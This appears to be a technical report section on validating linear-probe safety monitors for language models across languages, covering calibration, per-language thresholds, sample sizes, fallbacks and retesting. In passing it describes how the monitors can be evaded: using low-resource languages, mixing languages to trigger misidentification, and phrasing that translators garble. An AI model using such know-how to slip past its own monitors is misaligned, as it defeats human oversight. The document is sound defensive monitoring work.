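The most detailed evidence comes from probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 competition problems from English into nine languages, including Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. Eight model configurations answered every version five times. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted the share of the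 five answers that would be correct.

Each probe trained on 2,100 prompts, and all versions of a problem stayed in the same split. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the nine languages other than English:

| Training prompts | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 in English | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| 210 in each of the ten languages | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| 2,100 in the test language | 0.758 | 0.031 |

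To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted predictions into ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin they took the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The English probe ranked problems almost as well as a probe trained in the test language, but its calibration error was four times as large. The pattern held across all eight configurations. On average, the English probes had an AUROC of 0.697 and a calibration error of 0.095, compared with 0.746 and 0.032 for the probes trained in the test language.

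Some of this error is to be expected, because Qwen3-4B answered correctly 71.6% of the time in English, 32.2% in Telugu and 14.5% in Swahili. A probe trained only on English learns from problems that the model usually solves, and its training data doesn't show how much lower its predictions should be in Swahili.

Paganelli and colleagues then used such probes to choose which configuration should answer each problem, weighing predicted success against cost. With the settings that did best on validation data, English-trained probes led to correct answers 80.8% of the time. Rescaling their scores raised this to 85.0%, while training on all ten languages instead raised it to 86.6%. Across the range of cost settings, rescaling closed 26% of the gap between English and ten-language training (95% confidence interval, 10% to 39%).

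The 26% may understate how much rescaling can help. Each configuration had only one curve, fitted to all nine languages together. If a probe is overconfident in Swahili and underconfident in French, a single curve can't fully correct both. Separate curves for each language might have done better, but they couldn't have matched all the gains from ten-language training, which also improved the ranking, raising the average AUROC of the probes used for routing from 0.684 to 0.734.

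### English thresholds in other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger benchmark to show the effect of keeping the English threshold for other languages. It tests 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. These probabilities are model outputs rather than probe scores, but operators apply thresholds to both in the same way.

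Across 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than on the same items in English, while the models' confidence was only 1.8 points lower. On safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. Du and colleagues chose a threshold for each model so that 95% of answers above it were correct in English. In Tamil, only 90.0% of answers above the same thresholds were correct, so the error rate was twice that in English.

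A new threshold for Tamil restored the 95%, but only 60% of Tamil answers cleared it, compared with 86% of English answers at the English threshold. The Tamil threshold had to be much stricter because the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil (an AUROC of 0.853, against 0.895 in English).

Testing on machine-translated text can hide this problem. In all 23 comparisons, models did better on items that a language model had translated than on human translations of the same items. On Tamil reading comprehension, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations and 6.2 points lower with the language model's. An operator who sets a Tamil threshold on machine-translated prompts may therefore choose one that fails on text written by Tamil speakers.

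Thresholds sometimes transfer between languages. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads a speech model's activations to detect when someone has finished talking. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one language, the false alarm rate in other languages stayed between 3.5% and 6.5%. That task may depend less on the words than a safety probe's does, and a 5% limit is much easier to hold than a 1% limit.

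A threshold set to flag 1% of prompts can also flag a different share when the prompts come from another source. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that thresholds set to flag 1% of one collection of chatbot conversations, 46% of them in English, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. If a threshold set on an English dataset flags 3% of harmless Swahili prompts from another source, the tester should try it on English prompts from that source before attributing the difference to language.

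### What each repair can fix

An operator has five main options:

| Method | Data needed in each language | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all languages | A share of a common set of harmless prompts | The overall false-positive rate, but not differences between languages |
| One threshold per language | Harmless prompts | Unequal false-positive rates |
| Subtracting each language's mean | Harmless prompts, but fewer | A change in intercept |
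| Platt scaling per language | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | Scores that are wrong as probabilities |
| Training on all the languages | Labelled prompts for training, and more for testing | A change in direction, and often the scale too |

The first two use the same rule, which *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) describes for programs that detect machine-written text. To allow a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator takes negative cases, which for a safety probe are harmless prompts, and chooses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. The prompts can come from one language or from all languages together.

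Setting one threshold on pooled data can hide a large gap in detection rates between languages. In the earlier example, Language A's scores are all 1.5 lower than in English. If half the harmless prompts come from each language, a threshold of about 2.06 gives 1% false positives overall, averaged from 2% in English and 0.02% in Language A. The monitor then catches 97% of harmful requests in English and 67% in Language A. With a separate threshold set for 1% false positives in each language, it catches 95% in both. In Language B, which has half the English slope, a threshold set the same way catches only 37%.

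If harmless prompts are scarce, ordinary traffic can be used to set the threshold instead, provided harmful requests are rare. Suppose a monitor can catch 90% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, and its scores have normally distributed noise. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic catches 89% of the harmful requests. If 1% is harmful, most of the flagged requests are harmful, so the threshold is too strict and catches only 78%.

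**Subtracting the mean** fixes Language A completely. Some researchers subtract each language's average activation instead of its average score, which is equivalent for a linear probe because $w \cdot (h - m_L) = w \cdot h - w \cdot m_L$. The mean should come from harmless prompts, since the mean of all traffic also depends on how much of it is harmful. If 10% of traffic is harmful in one language and 1% in another, a slope of 4 puts their averages 0.36 apart. Subtracting those averages would remove a real difference, and the monitor would catch 91% of harmful requests in the first language instead of 95%.

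**Platt scaling** converts a score $s$ into a probability with a fitted curve:

$$p = \sigma(a + cs), \qquad c > 0.$$

The offset $a$ corrects a shift in the scores, and the multiplier $c$ corrects their spread. The curve always rises, so it keeps the order of prompts within a language. For a yes-or-no flag, fitting a separate curve for each language and then applying one shared threshold is equivalent to setting a threshold per language. The extra labels are worth collecting only if someone will read the scores as probabilities.

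A simpler version, temperature scaling, adjusts only the multiplier. It moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it can't fix the problem in Language A. Du and colleagues found that fitting a temperature to 500 labelled items per language cut the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%, but fitting it to 50 items gave no improvement. Reusing the English temperature left the models underconfident by 2.1 points on average.

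Only training the probe on all the languages can improve a poor ranking of examples, because it changes the direction the probe uses. This training doesn't guarantee equal false-positive rates, so the operator should still check the rate in each language and set separate thresholds where the rates differ.

### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

An operator might want a score to have the same error rates in every language and to be a calibrated probability in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this is generally impossible. They studied scores such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, but the proof applies to any score read as a probability.

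The main step is short. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests in a language that are harmful, known as the base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of harmful requests and $y$ the average score of harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average must equal $\pi$, so

$$\pi x + (1-\pi) y = \pi, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Measurement invariance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in every language, provided the harmful requests are equally severe. The left side is then the same everywhere, so the base rate must be too, unless the probe is perfect, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

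For example, suppose 10% of English requests are harmful, and a probe's scores average 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.05 for harmless ones. The overall average is 0.10, which matches the true rate, as calibration requires. If the probe works identically in Swahili but only 1% of Swahili requests are harmful, the average score there is 0.055, more than five times the true rate. The Swahili scores are therefore too high as probabilities, even though the probe measures harmfulness equally well in both languages.

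The same conflict affects flags. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones in two languages. Out of 100,000 requests in each:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The operator could raise the threshold in the second language until 48% of flags are correct there too. If the noise is normally distributed, the monitor would then catch only about 67% of harmful requests in that language instead of 90%.

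Psychometricians know a related problem. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, asks whether two people from different groups with the same test score should be expected to have the same level of the trait. Even with scalar invariance, the answer is usually no. Translated to probes, let the average English request have harmfulness 0 and the average Swahili request $\kappa$. Let $\omega$ be the share of the variance in scores that reflects harmfulness, not noise, and let $C$ be the score converted to the harmfulness scale. For a Swahili and an English request with the same score, the expected difference in harmfulness is

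$$\kappa(1-\omega_{\text{sw}}) + (\omega_{\text{sw}} - \omega_{\text{en}})\,C.$$

If $\kappa = -0.5$, $\omega$ is 0.8 in English and 0.6 in Swahili, and $C = 2$, the Swahili request is expected to be 0.6 less harmful than the English one. High scores are partly due to noise, so the best guess of a request's harmfulness lies between its score and the average for its language. Sočan connects this to the psychometrician Roger Millsap's theorem that invariance in measuring a trait and invariance in predicting from the score can hold together only under restrictive conditions.

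Equal error rates across languages seem the better aim when deciding whom to block. A harmless Swahili user shouldn't face more false alarms because of what other Swahili users send. Calibrated probabilities are more useful to reviewers with limited time, since they show where a review is most likely to find a real problem.

An operator can use the score to flag requests and separately convert it into a probability for reviewers, using the language's base rate of harmful requests. Suppose a request gets a calibrated score of 0.98 on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, which means odds of 49 to 1. If 0.1% of real requests in that language are harmful, the odds become 49 to 999, or a probability of about 5%. The conversion depends on an accurate base rate, and estimating a rate of 0.1% well requires checking thousands of requests.

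### How many prompts to collect

The number of prompts depends on how precisely the operator needs to know each error rate. If a monitor's false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 harmless prompts would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a point takes more:

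$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

| Goal in each language, at 95% confidence | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Bound the false-positive rate at 1%, with no false alarms | 300 harmless |
| Bound the false-positive rate at 0.1%, with no false alarms | 3,000 harmless |
| Estimate a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.5 points | 1,500 harmless |
| Estimate a true-positive rate of 90% to within 5 points | 140 harmful |
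| Estimate a true-positive rate of 90% to within 3 points | 385 harmful |

These numbers are for testing a threshold that the operator has already fixed. The operator needs a separate set of prompts to choose the threshold, and a small set makes that choice unreliable. If the operator uses the highest score from 100 harmless prompts as the threshold, the true false-positive rate will be above 1% about 37% of the time. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to 5%.

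*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses thresholds with a 95% guarantee of this kind for monitors of AI agents. The guarantee reduces detection somewhat, because the threshold has to be set higher in case the sample is unlucky. In the earlier example, where an exact 1% threshold catches 95% of harmful English requests, using the highest of 300 harmless scores as the threshold would catch about 90%. With 1,500 harmless prompts, the operator could use the ninth-highest score, keep the same guarantee and catch about 93%. An operator with thirty languages should still expect one or two of the thresholds to flag more than 1% of harmless requests.

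To measure the effect of small samples, Du and colleagues used labelled items in each language to fit thresholds for 95% accuracy, then tested the thresholds on the remaining items. Accuracy was 93.7% with thresholds fitted to 50 items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. Even fewer examples are needed for a rough division between equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, for which Aziz and colleagues often needed only one or two examples of each.

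All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble future traffic. Ten rewordings of one question provide little more information than one prompt, so an estimate from 1,500 harmless prompts built from 150 templates is much less precise than the table suggests.

### When the monitor gets the language wrong

Separate thresholds require a program that identifies the language of each request, and its mistakes can cause missed detections and false positives. With the 1% thresholds from the earlier example, a harmful request in Language A that is misidentified as English has a 57% chance of triggering a flag, instead of 95%. A harmless English request that is misidentified as Language A has a 20% chance, instead of 1%. If that happened to just 2% of harmless English requests, the English false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.4%.

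A user could also cause such mistakes on purpose, for example by adding a few English sentences to a harmful request in Language A. For short or mixed requests, a cautious operator could apply the lowest threshold among the plausible languages and send anything above it to a second model instead of blocking it. When setting thresholds, the operator should group prompts by the language the program assigns them, because that label determines which threshold applies during deployment.

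Identifying the language correctly isn't enough, because people write the same language in different ways. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) studied this in English with probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four registers, or writing styles. The researchers trained the probes on the textbook style and tested them on all four.

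These are the results for Llama-3-8B. The best threshold is the one that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and the last two columns follow from the accuracy and F1 that Mishra and colleagues report at a threshold of 0.5:

| Style | AUROC | Best threshold | Right answers accepted at 0.5 | Wrong answers accepted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 0.64 | 74% | 26% |
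| Patient | 0.73 | 0.97 | 51% | 22% |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 1.00 | 84% | 65% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.04 | 45% | 19% |

The swing in the best threshold from 0.04 to 1.00 overstates the difference between styles. Mishra and colleagues chose each best threshold on the same 200 answers they used to test it, and even then it raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points over a threshold of 0.5. The error rates at 0.5 are better evidence. The probe accepted 65% of wrong answers written as clinical notes and 26% of those in textbook style, a difference too large to be chance. However, the researchers used whichever layer worked best for each style, so the results may come from different probes, and the choice of layer could explain some of the difference.

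The scores were also poor estimates of probability, even for textbook answers. Across four models, the average calibration error was 0.23 for textbook answers and 0.36 to 0.40 for the other styles. Platt scaling lowered the overall average from 0.34 to 0.14. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, lowered it only to 0.23, probably because about 100 calibration examples were too few for such a flexible method.

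Training on a mix of all four styles raised AUROC by an average of 0.06 on the three unfamiliar ones and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook answers. An operator can also train on a mix of dialects and informal spellings, which is more practical than setting a separate threshold for every way of writing Swahili. The harmless prompts used to set the Swahili threshold should include each variety roughly as often as users write it. The operator should also count false alarms separately for each variety, because an overall rate of 1% for Swahili could combine 0.5% in standard Swahili with 5% in text-message spelling.

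## Deciding where a monitor can be trusted and when to test it again

An operator who knows the monitor's error rates in each language can decide how to use it there. The same probe might block English requests automatically, sort Swahili requests for a human reviewer, and not be used for Amharic.

### What each result allows

| Test result in a language | What the operator may use the monitor for | What the operator must add |
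|---|---|---|
| Intercept, slope and noise all match English | Flagging at the English threshold, and comparing average scores with English | Tests after every major change, and the language's base rate if anyone reads scores as probabilities |
| Only the intercept shifts | Ranking requests, and flagging at a separate threshold | That threshold, set on harmless prompts in the language |
| Ranking weakens | Sorting requests for review, if AUROC on hard negatives is still well above 0.5 | A probe trained in the language, or a second check on every request |
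| Only some harm categories fail | Flagging in the categories that passed | A separate check for the other categories until retraining fixes them |
| No evidence | Nothing on its own | Another check on every request, and a proper test |

No probe will match its English performance exactly in another language, so the operator should decide before testing how large a gap to tolerate. Suppose the limit is a true-positive rate five points below the English one, and a monitor catches 90% of 140 harmful prompts in each language, English and Hausa. If the two sets of prompts are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±7 points, so Hausa hasn't passed yet. With 385 prompts per language, the interval would shrink to about ±4 points and Hausa would pass. A small test that finds "no significant difference" belongs in the last row of the table.

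An attacker can pick any language the model understands, including one that few customers use. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in tests of ordinary use.

### When partial invariance is enough

When only some probes keep the same slope and intercept across languages, which is called partial invariance, those probes can still provide a common scale for comparing average harmfulness. But partial invariance isn't sufficient for a monitor that averages the raw scores of all its probes, because the average includes the ones that shifted.

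Suppose a monitor averages four probes that each score 0 for harmless English prompts and 4 for harmful ones, with a threshold of 2. Two of the probes score 1.5 lower in Swahili, so the average falls by 0.75. If the probes share all their noise, with an SD of 1, the monitor catches 89% of harmful Swahili requests, down from 97.7% in English. Dropping the two shifted probes restores the 97.7%, but the tester needs labelled prompts to identify them because the scores alone aren't enough to tell which pair shifted.

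The same question arises for categories of harm with a single probe. The Swahili monitor described earlier, which did badly only on theft, catches 90% of harmful requests when theft makes up a tenth of them, but would catch only 74% if theft made up half. Attackers who discover the gap will also use it. Partial invariance is therefore enough only if the failing categories are rare and fairly minor, or if another check covers them.

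The operator can't rely on the probe to pick out theft requests for that check, because the probe gives many of them low scores. A separate topic classifier could pick them out. It only has to detect that a request concerns other people's property, and a harmless request flagged by mistake would only get an extra check.

### Fallbacks for languages that fail

One option is to translate each request into English and run the monitor on the translation. In Language B from the earlier example, the monitor catches 50% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 2.3%, while in English it catches 97.7% at the same rate. If harmful requests that lose their meaning in translation score like harmless ones, translating first catches more harmful requests as long as more than half of all harmful requests keep their meaning.

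Some evidence for this approach comes from a related task. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bell and colleagues on toxic language, in which translating first beat multilingual classifiers, especially in low-resource languages. But a translator can lose the one word that makes a request harmful, and an attacker can look for wording that the translator garbles but the model interprets correctly. Translation also gives up much of the computation a probe saves, because a model has to process the English text separately. It can't replace a deception probe, since activations on a translation don't show what the model was doing with the original.

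A multilingual text classifier avoids the translation step. Alanova and colleagues tested a simple version in April 2026. They stored 13,811 English jailbreak prompts as vectors, using an embedding model that places sentences with similar meanings close together across languages. The score for a new prompt is its cosine with the nearest stored one. These are the true-positive rates with false positives limited to 1%:

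| Test set | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations |
|---|---|---|
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

Language explains little of the method's failure on Aegis, where it did no better in English than in translation. The method works when attacks follow familiar templates but misses most other harmful requests in every language tested. None of the languages was low-resource, so the results are little help in choosing a fallback for Amharic.

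Alanova and colleagues also report that their filter cut successful jailbreaks by an average of 96% on prompt-injection-safety. This is hard to reconcile with the filter catching about a quarter of the unsafe prompts. It may have run at a much looser threshold, since in another of their results on this test set it caught 98% of unsafe English prompts but flagged 80% of harmless ones.

Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger model takes less compute than checking everything with it. In the Gemini set-up described earlier, Kramár and colleagues found that combining the probe with the Gemini model gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

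This arrangement can fail in a language where the scores have shifted, because the probe's scores still determine which cases count as doubtful. Suppose the monitor clears everything below 1, flags everything above 3 and passes the rest to the stronger model. It clears only 0.1% of harmful requests in English, but 6.7% in Language A and 16% in Language B. The stronger model never receives those requests, so it can't catch them. Lowering both thresholds by 1.5 fixes the problem in Language A.

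In Language B, the operator could send every request to the stronger model. This is often practical for a low-resource language. If Amharic makes up 0.1% of traffic, checking all of it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of requests passed on. The operator would first need to test the stronger model in Amharic, since it may have blind spots like those of the AI judge in the joint government exercise.

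Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage, which uses little compute, can tolerate more false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, the first stage is a probe that sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system refuses 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.38% for the previous system.

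Operators should track the share passed on in each language, because an overall figure of 5.5% could combine 6% in English with 0.5% in Swahili. An unusually low share may mean that scores have dropped, and operators can spot one without labels.

Human review is the last resort, but there is little direct evidence on how well it works here. The Frontier Model Forum advises that reviewers of high-risk topics need both native fluency and expertise in the subject. Such reviewers are scarce, and reading 10,000 false alarms a day at two minutes each would take 333 hours.

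Reviewers who read only flagged requests also can't find the harmful ones the monitor missed. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and the monitor misses half of them, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests has only about a 40% chance of including a harmful one. Human review is best kept for small volumes and for checking the other fallbacks.

### When to repeat the tests

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can change the activations a probe reads. In October 2026, Tsatsos measured this effect in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using the English prompts in XSTest, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat version and a reasoning model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

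The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate dataset that includes harmless prompts with alarming content.

Geometry explains part of this. If safe and unsafe activations form two equally spread round clouds, then after a rotation of $\theta$ the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation a new probe could achieve. At 30° the fraction is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.95 only to 0.92. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98%, more than their angles predicted. Some of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The cosine between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for scoring labelled prompts with the old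 probe.

Thresholds did much worse. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. The ranking barely changed, so the scores probably rose overall, as in an intercept shift. Some of the flagged prompts may be harmful despite their labels, which come from the benchmark's moderation process.

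Tsatsos used English prompts, and each successor kept its base model's tokenizer. We therefore don't know whether a Swahili probe would survive these updates, or whether any probe would survive a new tokenizer. Until someone tests this, an operator should repeat at least the following:

| Change | What may break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The threshold, and possibly the ranking | Score the stored prompts in every language, then reset the thresholds |
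| New tokenizer | The ranking, the reading position and any lens watch-list | Convert prompts to tokens and back, then run the full test |
| New language, script or dialect | No earlier result applies | The full test, starting with the translations |
| Changed traffic | The false-positive rate and calibration | Estimate both again on recent requests |

If the new model uses a different number of values per activation, the old probe can't run. Otherwise, repeating the test after an update takes fairly little work, because the translations and labels don't depend on the model.

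Changes in traffic are harder to notice because nobody announces them. If the monitor goes from flagging 1% of Hausa requests to flagging 3%, native speakers can read 50 of the flagged requests to see whether attacks or false alarms have increased.

Test prompts also become less reliable over time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and replacing prompts regularly, since a public English test that leaks into training data can compromise its translations too. Replacing a quarter of the prompt families at a time would leave enough old ones to compare results with earlier tests.

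### What developers disclose

The Gemini probe paper gives detailed error rates, but none by input language. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 3% of attacks in very long prompts, 26% of those in multi-turn conversations and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Differences this large between kinds of attack are a good reason to publish results by language as well.

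OpenAI also uses classifiers that read activations. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they monitor two of the three GPT-5.6 models in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes their use against cyber abuse but doesn't mention input languages. The GPT-5.6 card reports its main results on disallowed content by category, not language, and OpenAI ran those tests without system-level safeguards. The jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also leave out the production classifiers. Both sets of tests measure the models' own behaviour, so they can't show how well the classifiers work in any language.

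Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language. Its multilingual results are in the capabilities chapter, and no heading in the safeguards chapter mentions language.

To judge a deployed probe, an outsider would need its true-positive and false-positive rates in Swahili, the number of prompts behind each rate, and the threshold policy. Neither the Gemini paper nor the OpenAI tests provide this information. Developers may have unpublished results, and they have a reason to withhold some of them because naming the weakest language would help attackers. They could still publish the number of languages tested and the range of error rates without naming the weakest language.

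### The minimum for a validation report

A validation report for internal use or a trusted auditor should contain at least:

- the property the probe should measure, the model version, tokenizer, layer, token position and threshold, and the date of the test
- the English results on matched harmless prompts, alongside a classifier that sees only the text
- for each language and script, where the prompts came from, who checked them and how often the raters disagreed
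- for each language, the AUROC on hard negatives, the changes in intercept, slope and noise, and both error rates at the deployed threshold, with confidence intervals
- results by category of harm, with the number of prompts in each
- the fallback for each language that failed, with the fallback's own error rates in that language
- a list of untested languages, and what happens to requests in them
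- the changes that will trigger a new test

The entry for Swahili might begin: "The monitor uses a separate threshold for Swahili. It caught 126 of 140 harmful prompts (90%, interval 84% to 94%) and flagged 2 of 300 harmless ones (0.7%, interval 0.1% to 2.4%). It failed the test on theft, so all requests about other people's property go to a second model."
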